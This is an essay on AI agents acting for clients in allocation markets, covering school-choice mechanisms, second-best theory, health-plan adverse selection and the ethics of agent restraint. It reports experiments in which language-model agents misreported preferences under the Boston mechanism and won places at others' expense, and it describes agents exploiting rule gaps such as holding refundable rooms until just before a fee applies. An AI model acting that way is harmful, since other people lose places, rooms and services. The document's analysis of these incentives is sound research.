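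In *Games of School Choice among Boston Students*, Ergin and Sönmez (2003) analyze the Boston procedure when every family plays strategically and knows the others' preferences and priorities. They call an assignment stable if no student prefers, to their own school, one that has a free place or has admitted someone with lower priority. Its Nash equilibria produce exactly the stable assignments. If an assignment isn't stable, some student could have got into a school they prefer by listing it first, so it wasn't an equilibrium. And if every student's first choice is the school they get in a stable assignment, nobody can do better by changing their list.

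Deferred acceptance with honest lists produces the stable assignment that every student likes at least as much as any other stable one. So if every family had an agent that played the Boston mechanism perfectly, no student would do better than in that assignment, and some might do worse.

Ortega (2025), in *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism*, calculates how much worse. He assumes n students, n schools with one place each, and random preferences and priorities. If all students are honest, the chance that nobody lists a given school first is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% when n is large. The other 63% of schools each admit a student who likes them best in the first round, so about 63% of students get their favourite. If students are strategic, that share falls towards zero in every equilibrium as the market grows. With 1,000 students, the average student gets their 7th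 choice if everyone is honest and their 145th in the worst equilibrium.

The best equilibrium is much closer to the honest result, and a real city may have only one equilibrium. Researchers computed the stable assignments for Boston's main entry year to elementary school in 2005–06 and 2006–07, with more than 2,800 students each year, and found just one each time. Students there have priority at schools near home or where a sibling is enrolled, and families tend to prefer those schools anyway. The 145th choice therefore shows what can happen in theory, but strategic agents in a city like Boston would more likely get their clients roughly the same places as deferred acceptance.

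A city also gives up little by abandoning the Boston mechanism, even if every student would have been honest under it. In *Asymptotic Equivalence of Immediate and Deferred Acceptance*, Ortega (2026) simulates markets with 10,000 honest students, who on average get their 8.44th choice under Boston and their 9.74th under deferred acceptance. He proves that the ratio of these two averages approaches one as markets grow.

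Strategic agents would also make the Boston procedure look better than it is. Featherstone and Niederle (2016) presume that it is popular because it maximises the number of students who get the first choice they report. When B's agent lists Y first and gets it, officials record that B got a first choice, although B wanted X. In the equilibria that Ergin and Sönmez construct, every student gets the school they listed first. A city full of strategic agents could report that nearly all students got their first choice even if very few got the school they liked best.

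### Families who list honestly

Not all families rank schools strategically. Before Boston replaced its school assignment procedure in 2005, a group of about 180 well-informed parents met regularly to discuss it. They advised listing a good school with few applicants first, or following a popular first choice with a safe second. But in data from 2000 to 2004, nearly 20% of students listed two oversubscribed schools as their top choices, and 27% of those students got no school they had listed.

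Strategic families can gain at the expense of honest ones. Suppose C also likes X best, so all three students have the same preferences. If everyone is honest, B gets Y under either procedure because B has priority there. But if C's agent lists Y first, C gets the place under Boston before B applies for it, and B ends up at Z. *Sincere and Sophisticated Players in the Boston Mechanism* proves more generally that honest students in effect lose their priority to strategic ones. In the Boston equilibrium that is best for students, every strategic student does at least as well as under deferred acceptance. This may explain why the leader of the Boston parents' group spoke against changing the procedure.

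If B also gets an agent and it lists Y first, B wins the place back. If every family had an agent, the advantage would therefore disappear, and the families would get the same places as they would have with honest lists, deferred acceptance and no agents. Until then, each additional strategic agent can make an honest list riskier for families without one. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), an evidence review, finds that when procedures can be manipulated, many families act strategically, often to the disadvantage of less informed families.

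Honest families don't always lose, however. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) study large markets where many students have equal priority. They find that many honest students prefer Boston to deferred acceptance, while many strategic students prefer deferred acceptance. For example, an honest student whose favourite is a popular school may gain under Boston when strategic families avoid that school.

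An agent may need very little information to play Boston well. B's agent needed to know only that A would list X first and had priority there. B then had no chance of getting X, so it lost nothing by moving X down the list. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) shows that knowing the preferences of just two other participants can be enough to make a false list safe and advantageous. A company whose agents served thousands of families in one city would know far more, and would have to decide whether an agent may use one client's list to help another.

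According to a timeline in a masterclass by Parag Pathak for ABFER, an Asian research network, England banned a similar class of procedures, called First Preference First, in 2007, and Chicago abandoned its own partway through an admissions round in 2009.

### When strength of preference matters

The best argument for keeping the Boston mechanism is that ranked lists don't show how strongly people feel. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Yeon-Koo Che and Yosuke Yasuda developed it in 2011. Suppose students A, B and C all rank the schools X, Y, Z, and none has priority at any school, so a lottery decides. X is worth 100 points to each student and Z is worth nothing. Y is worth 80 to A but only 20 to B and C.

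| Average points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deferred acceptance** | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| **Boston, strategic lists** | 80 | 50 | 50 |

Under deferred acceptance, each student has an equal chance of each school. Under the Boston mechanism, A's agent lists Y first and is certain to get it, so B and C each have a 50% chance of X. All three are better off on average. B wouldn't gain by copying A, because that would give B only a 50% chance of a school worth 20 points. A student has to give up a chance of X to try for Y, much as a buyer gives up money, and only A is willing to do that.

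In this case, giving everyone a strategic agent would be an improvement, since the agents would probably find such choices more reliably than families do. But the benefit depends on nobody knowing the lottery numbers in advance, so a city that wants this benefit should collect the lists before it draws the numbers. If it draws them first and the agents can see them, each agent will list the best school its client's number can win, and the averages will return to 60, 40 and 40.

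Ortega cites three empirical studies suggesting that switching from the Boston mechanism to deferred acceptance would lower students' welfare. So the case for deferred acceptance is strongest where most places are allocated by detailed, known priorities, and weaker where they are allocated by lottery and everyone has good advice.

Course allocation raises a similar problem, because each student needs several courses. Eric Budish and Estelle Cantillon studied Harvard Business School's system in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem* (2012). A computer goes through the students in random order, gives each the highest-ranked course on their list that still has seats, then reverses the order for the next round. A student whose favourite is an obscure seminar can gain by listing a popular course first, because the seminar will probably still have seats later. Budish and Cantillon found that students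 did misreport this way and were significantly worse off as a result. As more students list popular courses first, those courses fill sooner, which gives others a reason to do the same. Agents that did this for every student could well increase the loss.

Yet students did better under this system than they would have under a strategy-proof alternative, in which each student in a random queue picks all their courses at once. Suppose two students each need two courses and rank the same four one-seat courses in the same order. In the queue, one student gets the best two and the other gets the worst two. If they take turns as at Harvard, one gets the first and fourth, and the other gets the second and third. A strategy-proof procedure is therefore not necessarily the best one available.

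### How language models fill in their lists

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested agents running on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five applicants competed for five places, presented as jobs, high schools or nurseries. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made manipulation as easy as possible.

Under deferred acceptance, the agents reported their preferences honestly about 95% of the time in two sets of preferences, compared with about 55% for people in an earlier experiment that used the same sets. In a random queue where each applicant picks one place, the agents were honest 99% to 100% of the time, compared with 40% to 60% for people in other studies. Under the Boston mechanism, the agents often misreported, and those that did often got a better place at someone else's expense. The same models' honesty therefore depended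 largely on what the rule rewarded, as one would expect of loyal agents.

The agents sometimes misjudged what the allocation rule rewarded. Top trading cycles, in which students in effect swap their priorities, is strategy-proof, so a false list could not have helped a client. Yet Gemini's agents were typically honest only 70% to 90% of the time under it. In a modified version of deferred acceptance where lying sometimes helps, agents that lied often did worse.

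The experiment also compared these rules with open negotiation, where agents for both sides talked and made offers for up to 30 rounds. When the researchers paired the agents at random each round, at most 60% of trials in any setting ended in a stable assignment, compared with at least 86% in every setting under deferred acceptance. When applicants could choose whom to approach, negotiation sometimes did as well as deferred acceptance but usually did worse. This suggests that easier bargaining won't make such rules unnecessary.

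A clearer explanation of the rules can prevent many mistakes. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) gave four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a deferred acceptance problem with four students and four schools. On average, the models put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. This fell to 0.2% when a short note explained that a rejection only sends a student on to the next choice. Prompts to plan through the rounds or think about the other students made the models do worse overall. An agent that tries too hard to outwit a strategy-proof rule can therefore harm its own client.

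### Races for tables and tickets

First come, first served is also a rule, and it rewards speed. In the example of a thousand diners and forty free tables, each worth $100 to a diner, people will keep buying the $30 premium agent until about 133 have one. Each buyer then has a 30% chance of a table, which is worth the $30 they paid, and the other 867 diners have no chance. Together the buyers spend about $4,000, the full value of the tables, so the diners as a group gain nothing from the free tables.

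Existing laws deal with only part of this problem. The federal BOTS Act of 2016 forbids people to get around the security measures or purchase limits on ticket sites, or to sell tickets they know someone obtained that way. New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, which took effect in early 2025, forbids third-party services to list or sell reservations without the restaurant's written agreement. But an agent that keeps to the limits and buys two tickets for its own client probably doesn't break the federal law, however fast it is, and clients' agents would still race one another even if every reseller disappeared.

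A lottery removes the reason to race. The restaurant could accept requests all day and then draw forty names. A request in the first second would have the same chance as one in the last hour, so diners would have no reason to pay for a premium agent and would keep the full $4,000 between them. If cancelled tables also go into the next draw, a reseller can't cancel a booking and instantly rebook it in a buyer's name.

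Agents can still interfere with one another when tables are allocated by lottery. Suppose 25 restaurants have forty tables each, exactly enough for the thousand diners, and each restaurant holds its own draw. Every agent will enter all 25 because entry is free. About 36% of the diners will win nothing, while about 26% will win two or more tables and have to cancel the extras.

A single draw for all the restaurants would avoid this. Each agent would submit a ranked list for Saturday night, and the platform would put the diners in random order and give each in turn the highest-ranked restaurant on their list that still had a table. All thousand would get a table if they listed every restaurant. This is the random queue in which Hoshino's agents were almost always honest, and it is strategy-proof as long as nobody can enter twice. It still doesn't account for how much each diner wants a table.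 That matters little for dinner, but at a clinic urgent patients should come first.

### What is left for a loyal agent to do

A strategy-proof rule lets clients safely report their true preferences, but they still have to know what those preferences are. Shahidi and colleagues point out that most matching platforms, such as Upwork and Tinder, don't ask for full rankings because people find them too hard to produce. The platforms use simpler recommendation systems instead, which tend to show everyone the same "best" options. An agent could help by noticing patterns its client has missed. For example, a house buyer may keep choosing homes with large windows near parks without ever saying that light and greenery matter.

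This kind of help can also benefit other people. In the original example with three schools, suppose A's agent works out that the journey to X would take 90 minutes a day, and A realises she would be happier at Z. She lists Z first, B gets X and C gets Y, so all three get their first choice even though the agent was working only for A. The agent's research could also have led A to a school that somebody else wanted, but she would then have got the place only if she had priority there.

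Agents could also look for swaps after the places are final. Ergin and Sönmez give an example in which deferred acceptance leaves two students each holding the other's favourite school. Swapping would help both without moving the third student, but it would give one of them a place at a school where the third student has higher priority. Hoshino and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of students in New York City could have had a school they ranked higher if the city had relaxed its priorities. But if families could swap freely, agents would have a reason to list popular schools just to trade them, and an honest list would no longer always be a family's best choice.

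Strategy-proofness also means only that a family can't gain by misreporting its preferences. The family may still gain by improving its priority, for instance by renting a flat closer to the school. If C's family did this and moved ahead of B at Y, deferred acceptance would give Y to C and send B to Z. B's agent would then look for a closer flat too, and both families could end up paying more rent to compete for the same place. A city can reduce this incentive by giving less weight to addresses and more to lottery numbers, though some children would then have longer journeys to school.

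## Whether better agents help when other conditions already fail

A city can change how it assigns school places, but many of the other failures described so far will probably last for years. While they do, bringing markets closer to the welfare theorem's other conditions does not necessarily improve the outcome, as the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 with their theorem of the second best. Defenders of loyal agents may reply that better agents will still keep buyers well informed and make sellers compete, but this may not leave people better off overall if they don't pay for the noise or crowding they cause.

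### Cheap jet skis on a quiet lake

Suppose one firm rents out jet skis on a lake. Visitors want Q hours a day when the price is P = 100 − Q dollars an hour. Each hour costs the firm $20 and, because of the noise, costs the people who live around the lake e dollars. The firm's profit is (100 − Q − 20)Q, which is highest at 40 hours, so it charges $60. Then visitors' agents find other firms willing to bring jet skis to the lake. Competition forces the price down to $20, and visitors rent 80 hours.

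Apart from the noise, Q hours of rentals are worth 80Q − Q²/2 to visitors and firms together, which is $2,400 at 40 hours and $3,200 at 80. Total surplus is this value minus the harm from the noise, eQ.

| Noise cost per hour | Surplus at 40 hours | Surplus at 80 hours | Effect of the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2,000 | $2,400 | +$400 |
| $20 | $1,600 | $1,600 | 0 |
| $50 | $400 | –$800 | –$1,200 |

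The agents make visitors and firms $800 better off in total but add 40 hours of noise, so they do good on balance only if the noise does less than $20 of harm an hour. If it does $50 of harm an hour, visitors gain $2,400, the original firm loses $1,600 and the residents lose $2,000. The monopolist had been overcharging by $40 an hour, and a tax equal to the harm from noise would have added $50, so the high price was already preventing most of the noise that the tax would have prevented.

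A noise tax on its own has the same problem. The next table shows total surplus when the noise costs $50 an hour and the town either ignores it or taxes rentals by that amount.

| | No tax | $50 tax |
|---|---|---|
| **One firm** | $400 | $337.50 |
| **Agents force the price down to cost plus tax** | –$800 | $450 |

Taxing the monopolist lowers total surplus because it already rents out nearly the right number of hours, and the tax cuts that number to 15. Making both changes gives the best result, although either one alone lowers total surplus.

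The second best is the best outcome achievable when at least one condition for full efficiency cannot be met. Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem is that reaching it generally requires departing from other conditions too. If one condition fails, meeting another may therefore raise or lower welfare. In *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, Lipsey gives an example with three goods that matter equally to consumers, one of which carries a 10% tax that nobody can remove. The tax shifts some spending to the other two goods, and a small tax on one of them shifts part of it back. The best tax on that good is 4.8%, and abolishing a tax on it lowers welfare if the rate was below 9.8%.

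The theorem holds for any goal that someone is trying to maximise, not only welfare. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends it to the choice of moral and political principles. It may well apply to Goodin's scheme of universal advocacy too. If some people will never have an advocate, making everyone else's advocates more devoted could leave the interests of those without one even less protected.

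### Employees who choose better health plans

Health insurance is the best-known case of better choices making a market worse. Suppose two employees, a healthy man and a sick woman, both have a generous plan. Compared with a basic plan, the extra cover costs the insurer $1,000 a year for him and $3,000 for her, and each would pay up to $100 more than their own cost. The insurer charges both of them the average, $2,000. He would be $900 better off with the basic plan but has never looked into it, which keeps her price down. When his new agent switches him, the insurer has to raise her price to $3,000. He gains $900 and she loses $1,000, so total surplus falls from $200 to $100.

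*Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (Handel 2013) studied this effect at a large American employer. The firm changed its health plans and made all its employees choose again. In later years, anyone who did nothing stayed in the same plan, even when prices had changed. Handel compared the two situations to estimate the strength of employees' inertia, meaning their tendency to stick with old choices. Employees behaved as if switching plans would cost them about $2,000.

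He then simulated a policy that removed three quarters of this inertia. With premiums held fixed, employees chose better plans and were better off. But when premiums adjusted to reflect who was in each plan, healthier people left the generous plans, which made those plans more expensive, and employees were worse off on average. The policy roughly doubled the existing welfare loss from adverse selection. Loyal agents would presumably remove even more of the inertia, since they can compare every plan every year.

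Handel, Kolstad and Spinnewijn (2018), in *Information Frictions and Adverse Selection*, work out when such policies help. They split what a person will pay for cover into three parts:

w = s + c + f

Perfect advice removes the effect of mistakes and missing information on people's decisions to buy health insurance. This does harm if those errors were leading people who were close to dropping their cover to keep it, because adverse selection already leaves too few people insured. Perfect advice also changes who buys. Cover goes to those who value protection from risk most if that is mainly how people differ. If they differ mainly in what their treatment will cost the insurer, perfect advice sorts them by that cost, and prices rise.

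Handel and colleagues measured all three parts for more than 35,000 employees of one firm, using their medical claims and a survey of what they knew about their plans. Mistakes raised what people would pay for generous cover by $1,787 on average, and people differed much more in cost than in how much they valued protection. Both facts suggest that good advice would do harm. The table shows the simulated share of employees with generous cover and the effect of risk adjustment, in which insurers with healthier customers pay insurers with sicker ones.

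| | No risk adjustment | Half effective | Fully effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choices with the usual mistakes** | 84.6% | 87.1% | 88.5% |
| **Choices without mistakes** | 9.1% | 51.6% | 63.5% |

Without mistakes or risk adjustment, the market for generous cover nearly disappears, and employees get only 15% of the surplus it could provide. The researchers also estimate that these employees place little value on the extra protection, so the loss per person is much smaller than the percentage suggests. Even fully effective risk adjustment leaves welfare slightly lower than it was with the mistakes, though fewer people then waste large sums on the wrong plan.

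### Where better choices raise welfare

Inertia also gives insurers power over prices, because they can charge more when customers won't leave, so agents that get customers to switch weaken that power while worsening adverse selection. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* (Saltzman, Swanson and Polsky, 2021) examines nearly ten million plan choices on California's public insurance exchange, where four insurers dominate and risk adjustment already operates. Nearly 80% of people who renewed kept the same plan. The paper estimates the average cost of switching at $2,324 a year, or 44% of the average premium, and simulates the market without that cost.

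| Simulated market | Change in average premium | Welfare gain per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| As it is | –13.2% | $902 |
| Insurers charge only their average cost | –0.9% | $547 |
| No risk adjustment | –10.9% | $658 |
| Neither market power nor risk adjustment | –2.9% | $250 |

About 3% of consumers give up insurance in the first simulation, but the benefits of lower premiums and better choices outweigh this. The gain is largest where insurers have market power and risk adjustment limits selection. It remains positive without either feature, so they can't fully explain why Handel found a loss. The employees he studied may have differed less in which plan suited them.

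Some of what looks like inertia may also reflect real drawbacks of switching, such as having to change doctors. An agent could fill in the forms, but a new doctor still wouldn't know the patient. Saltzman and colleagues find that removing inertia still raises welfare unless more than 80% of it reflects such drawbacks.

*Regulation of Insurance with Adverse Selection and Switching Costs* estimates that Americans choosing prescription drug cover under Medicare would also gain from making active choices, by an average of $400 to $600 a year each. Switching costs helped sustain adverse selection in that market, whereas they limited it at the employer Handel studied.

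People act on software's advice about drug plans. In an experiment by the health economist Kate Bundorf and colleagues, people who received information about plans were more likely to switch plans and to choose one that lowered their total spending on drugs. The effect was stronger when an algorithm added a recommendation. But the people likely to respond most to advice were the least likely to ask for it, so agents that offered it unprompted would change the market much more than a website people have to seek out.

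Models of ordinary shopping also give mixed results. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), an AI assistant always increases consumer surplus when the platform carries one range of products, but when it carries another, the effect depends on which equilibrium sellers reach. Lower prices alone don't show that consumers are better off, because the assistant also changes what they buy. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) simulates two sellers of subscriptions with complicated charges. Its evidence on the effects of more accurate buyers is stronger when the sellers' strategies are fixed than when the sellers can respond.

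*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) points out that better shopping can also affect what later buyers learn. Suppose an agent questions a tent seller in detail and learns that the tent leaks. Its client doesn't buy the tent, and so never writes the bad review that would have warned the next customer. But if the platform publishes the agent's questions and the seller's answers, later customers may learn more than they would have from a review. The effect on them depends on what the platform records and shares, as well as on how good the agent is.

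### Rules made for people who get tired

The employees who never compared health plans were unknowingly restraining one another. The drivers who had never heard of the narrow road were doing the same, because their ignorance kept it from filling up. Many public services rely on a similar restraint. They let people complain, appeal or apply as often as they like because few people have the patience to do so repeatedly.

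In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for services where AI had removed this limit. They scanned 12 countries and found 84 cases in which officials or other credible sources attributed a surge in the number or complexity of requests to AI. In 87% of these cases, people used language models to produce legal or official text but still handled the rest of the process themselves. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, had 55% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 and largely blamed AI. Some letters to these courts exceeded 4,000 pages.

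These cases can't show how much of the growth AI caused, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT. The strain has been moderate so far. In the more serious cases, a successful request was worth a lot to the person making it, or the law obliged officials to process it, and the service had few limits on how much anyone could send. Schmitz and colleagues say that such a service's resilience was "owed to friction rather than design".

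Suppose a man has a 3% chance of winning $10,000 in court. The claim is worth $300 to him, so he won't give up a weekend he values at $500 to prepare it. If his agent can prepare it for $10, he will file, even after the agent tells him he will almost certainly lose. The court and the defendant may then spend $1,000 dealing with it. *The New Pro Se* suggests that flattering chatbots may also persuade people that weak claims are strong. A more honest agent would prevent some of these filings, but not those that, like this man's, are worth filing even when the person knows the odds.

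Friction also limits how strictly people enforce rules. Suppose an illegally parked car costs other drivers $10 in delays, and wardens catch one car in twenty. A $200 fine then costs a driver $10 per offence on average, which matches the harm. If residents' agents watch the street and report every car, the driver pays $200 every time. A plumber who would gain $50 by stopping outside a flooded house will now drive on, although stopping would do only $10 of harm. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) discusses such "perfect enforcement", in which even the most minor offences lead to a penalty. Once every offence is reported, the fine needs to fall to $10 to match the harm.

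The old friction was not necessarily good, since complicated forms deter poor and vulnerable people most, including many whom the service exists to help. Schmitz and colleagues note that the British government bases benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. Suppose 70 of 100 eligible people claim $100 each, and agents then get the other 30 to apply. If the budget stays at $7,000, everyone gets $70. The original claimants lose $30 each, but the 30 who never managed the forms may well need the money more.

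### What to do without good information

The theorem is less discouraging when markets are separable, meaning that a failure in one does not change what is best in another. The economists Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston argued in the 1960s that a failure in one such market does not make the others unpredictable. Few markets are fully separable, because money saved in one can be spent in another, but the links are often weak. Suppose kettle-buying agents create $1,000 of surplus in a town, and people use some of their savings to rent jet skis for two more hours. If the noise does $50 of harm an hour, the agents still do $900 of good overall.

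The economist Yew-Kwang Ng defended simple rules in a different way in 1977. Suppose jet skis rent at cost for 80 hours a day. It is equally likely that every hour harms the town by $20 through noise or that every hour benefits it by $20 through extra trade for cafés. The best number of hours is 60 if rentals are harmful and 100 if they are beneficial. Cutting rentals to 70 hours would gain $150 in the first case and lose $250 in the second, because each additional hour away from the best number loses more money than the last. Ng concludes that people who don't know which way to move should follow the rule that would be right in a perfect market, which here means keeping the price at cost.

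Lipsey objects that this argument would justify keeping whatever arrangement already exists. Suppose the monopolist still rents out 40 hours, and noise is equally likely to cost $20 or $60 an hour. The best number of hours is then 60 or 20. Raising rentals to 50 would gain $150 or lose $250, so by Ng's reasoning the town should leave the monopoly alone. Lipsey also doubts that each further step away from the optimum always does more harm than the last. Even an enormous tax on peanuts couldn't reduce a country's welfare to zero, so the losses must level off somewhere. In *Theory of Third Best*, Ng replies that people can still get useful advice from his approach if they apply it properly, and says he never meant to refute the theorem of the second best.

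The two examples lead to different conclusions because they assume different kinds of ignorance. In Ng's example, the unpriced effects average zero, so agents that broke the monopoly would raise surplus by $800 on average. In Lipsey's, the noise costs $40 an hour on average, so the same agents would lower surplus by $800 on average. Ng's assumption seems more accurate for kettles and most other ordinary goods, so better agents would probably help there. It is a poor assumption for courts and recruiters' inboxes, where we already know that extra use harms others.

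The theorem doesn't support weakening agents either. If the jet skis' noise costs only $10 an hour, agents too weak to break the monopoly leave the town $400 a day worse off. A deliberately imperfect agent can be useful in some markets. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which an AI adviser biases its recommendations to lower a monopolist's price. But designing such an adviser takes detailed knowledge of the market, and the same bias could lead to bad purchases where sellers already compete.

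### What one needs to know about a market

*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an article in the Cato Journal, says second-best theory might be useful for blackboard demonstrations but cannot advance the analysis of public issues. That seems too harsh. Lipsey himself recommends asking narrow questions, such as where to put a bridge to reduce traffic most, and doesn't ask anyone to model the whole economy before building it. According to *Second‐Best Theory*, a survey of the field, economists also included second-best effects in the cost–benefit analysis of public programmes.

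For agents, a rough calculation often needs only three quantities. Let G be what buyers and sellers together gain from better agents, ΔQ the increase in the activity that affects outsiders, and e the average harm from each extra unit. The change in total surplus is then

G − e × ΔQ

For the jet skis, this is 800 − 40e. Agents that spare hotel guests the effort of avoiding hidden charges probably help even if hotels cause some nuisance to neighbours, because guests gain without greatly changing how many nights they stay. If agents lead people to buy less of something harmful, ΔQ is negative and the effect on outsiders is a further benefit. An exact value for e is often unnecessary. If jet ski noise costs between $5 and $15 an hour, the agents do good throughout that range.

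But the harm per unit can rise as more people use agents, as it did on the narrow road, and this makes small trials misleading. If researchers give job-hunting agents to 1% of applicants in a city, those applicants may do much better than the rest while recruiters barely notice the extra work. The trial measures what an agent does for its client when everything else stays the same, as Handel's simulation did with premiums held fixed. To learn what happens when everyone has an agent, researchers would have to give agents to nearly all applicants in some cities and none in others, then wait for employers to adjust.

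## Restraining the agent or changing the rules

Some failures are clear enough to act on without waiting for trials on that scale. In the conference town, one agent held five refundable hotel rooms until nine in the evening. This was worth about $40 to its client but cost the hotels and four would-be guests $600. Hotels could prevent this by charging for late cancellations. The agent could release the spare rooms at noon even though holding them is free. Or the delegates' agents could all book through a shared system that records how many rooms each client needs.

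### Loyal agents under better rules

Once there is a cancellation fee, the agent gives up the spare rooms for its own client's sake. The main attraction of changing the rules is that the agent doesn't have to weigh anyone else's interests, and its client never has to wonder whether it is doing so. People will confide in an agent that is wholly theirs, and the agent serves them better when it knows more. Strategy-proof school procedures work especially well in this respect, because under them an agent helps its client most by reporting the client's true preferences.

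But rules tend to come late and leave gaps. Heath concedes that the law is "a somewhat blunt instrument", as Endörfer and Larue point out in their critique of him. Governments often lack the facts they need, and enforcing a detailed rule can cost more than the failure it corrects. Loyal agents make this harder by looking for the gaps. If hotels charge only for cancellations after six o'clock, the agent will hold all five rooms until 5:59. Hotels will still fill some of those rooms, so the rule helps, but less than a release at noon would. A loyal agent will also help its client campaign against any new rule that would cost the client money.

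Platforms can act faster than legislatures. A booking site could change its cancellation terms in an afternoon. But it has less reason to when the losses fall on people who aren't its customers, and the travellers who found the town full may never have had an account there.

### The implicit morality of the market

Until a rule is in place, someone has to decide how agents should behave. In 1981 the philosopher Christopher McMahon proposed what he called the implicit morality of the market. On this view, markets exist to produce efficient outcomes. They do so only under the welfare theorem's conditions, so traders should not undermine those conditions. The condition of adequate information rules out lying, deceptive packaging and taking advantage of a buyer's mistaken beliefs, and the condition of price-taking rules out conspiring to fix prices. McMahon thought ordinary morality could override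 these requirements. For example, employers may have to warn workers of layoffs even if instant dismissal would be more efficient.

Heath developed a very similar view into an ethics for managers. His *Business Ethics without Stakeholders* (2006) contrasts it with a narrower ethics based only on a manager's duty to shareholders. On Heath's view, managers should not exploit market failures, even where the law lets them. They should keep unpriced harms low, tell customers what the firm knows about its products, and not lobby for tariffs. In general, they should "behave as though market conditions were perfectly competitive".

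This leaves most of an agent's loyalty intact. The hotel agent may still bargain hard for a cheap room and outbid other guests, since it would do both in a perfect market. But in a perfect market it would also have to pay for the rooms it kept empty, so it should release them.

A manager could object that none of this is part of the job, which is to serve the firm. Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Professionalism, Agency, and Market Failures*, accepts that the firm, not the market, defines a manager's role, but argues that the duty falls on the firm's owners and that managers inherit it because an agent may do only what its principal may do. By the same reasoning, if it would be wrong for the delegate to phone round and hold five rooms himself, it is wrong for his software to do it, and software that refuses isn't denying him anything he was entitled to.

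The principle needs care when an agent repeats a harmless act thousands of times. Any diner may check whether a restaurant has a free table, and the agent that looked "hundreds of times every hour" only repeated that permitted act. The limit should therefore apply to the total burden a client imposes, whether by hand or through software.

### Knowledge, rivals and clients who leave

Endörfer and Larue object that the duty requires knowledge that nobody in an imperfect market has. Their example is a factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river upstream of its customers. The best amount of waste may not be zero, because the savings can make the customers' goods cheaper. Suppose each tonne dumped saves $100, and the first four tonnes do $30, $60, $90 and $120 of harm respectively. The best amount is then three tonnes. But the manager doesn't know these figures, and residents who hope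 for compensation have a reason to exaggerate the harm. A market for pollution would show what clean water is worth to people, but the problem arose because there is no such market.

This argument is persuasive about exact amounts but less so about direction, because a manager who is dumping fifty tonnes can be fairly sure that dumping less would be better. The hotel agent also doesn't need a market to know that four empty rooms in a full town cost other people more than $40.

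Endörfer and Larue would replace Heath's duty with a weaker one, under which traders should not discriminate unfairly or exploit market failures that will foreseeably impose severe, unjustifiable burdens on others. Under this duty, an agent that held three hospital appointments for a client who needed one could be acting wrongly, but the hotel agent probably would not be. That seems too lenient, because an agent can reasonably hold back when the harm is plain and avoiding it would cost the client a fifteenth of what it costs others, even if nobody suffers severely.

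Because of the theorem of the second best, McMahon thought his rules had only indirect relevance to most real businesses, and Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, denies that Heath's version applies to them. Under Heath's code, the lone jet-ski firm should stop overcharging and also count the noise as a cost. If the noise is bad enough, only stopping the overcharging would do more harm than ignoring the code entirely.

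Restraint may also achieve nothing if a rival does the same harm instead. Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of the Irish bank AIB, argued that if AIB had stopped lending during the property bubble, competitors would have met its customers' requests "within the following week". If the hotel agent releases four rooms at noon and another delegate's agent holds them until nine, the travellers still stay at home. Restraint is worthwhile where the gain goes to people who will make good use of it, as when no other delegate wants spare rooms and four travellers get beds.

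Even then, the client may leave. A delegate who learns that his agent gave up $40 of convenience for strangers can switch to one that won't. Heath accepts that a firm that obeyed all his rules when its competitors didn't "would be quickly eliminated from the marketplace". He says the duty remains, though competitive pressure may sometimes excuse a breach. But the duty doesn't help the travellers if the scrupulous agents have gone out of business. Clients also care about price and competence, so a good agent can probably survive small sacrifices but not large ones.

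### Agents with a mediator

Both problems shrink if all the agents hold back together. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) propose mediators, which are people or systems that steer competing agents toward better outcomes. A mediator can ban some options, attach payments to others, recommend actions, or choose what information to reveal.

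In one of their games, two firms choose agents to negotiate a contract. Each firm can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second firm can add a tool that looks up market prices. Each cell shows the first firm's payoff, then the second's.

| | First firm: expensive | First firm: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Second firm: expensive** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Second firm: cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
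| **Second firm: expensive, with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Second firm: cheap, with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Whatever the other firm does, the first does better with the cheap model and the second does best with the cheap model and the tool. Each ends up with 3.90, for a total of 7.80. If a mediator bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but the total rises to 8.47, the highest in the table. When both firms use cheap models, the tool costs more than it adds to the deal, and the second firm wants it only because it gets that firm a larger share.

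The ban leaves the second firm slightly worse off, with 3.85 instead of 3.90. The first firm gains 0.72, so it could pay the second 0.10 and both would be better off, but the ban doesn't require it to. The payoffs come from formulas that Madmon and Tennenholtz chose for illustration. In a real market, banning a price tool could easily hurt the side that knows less.

A mediator can sometimes help just by making recommendations, without the power to ban anything. In another of their games, two agents must use the same format to communicate. Free text gives the first client 5 and the second 3, a structured format gives them 3 and 5, and a mismatch gives each of them -2. If each client chooses at random, with the odds that are best given what the other does, mismatches are common and the clients' combined payoff averages only about 1.8. A mediator can toss a coin and recommend the same format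 to both, which gives each client 4 on average, for a total of 8. Neither client gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it.

But the clients would have the same reason to obey a mediator that always recommended free text. The total would still be 8, with the first client always getting 5 and the second 3. Whoever controls a mediator can therefore favour one side while both still have reason to obey.

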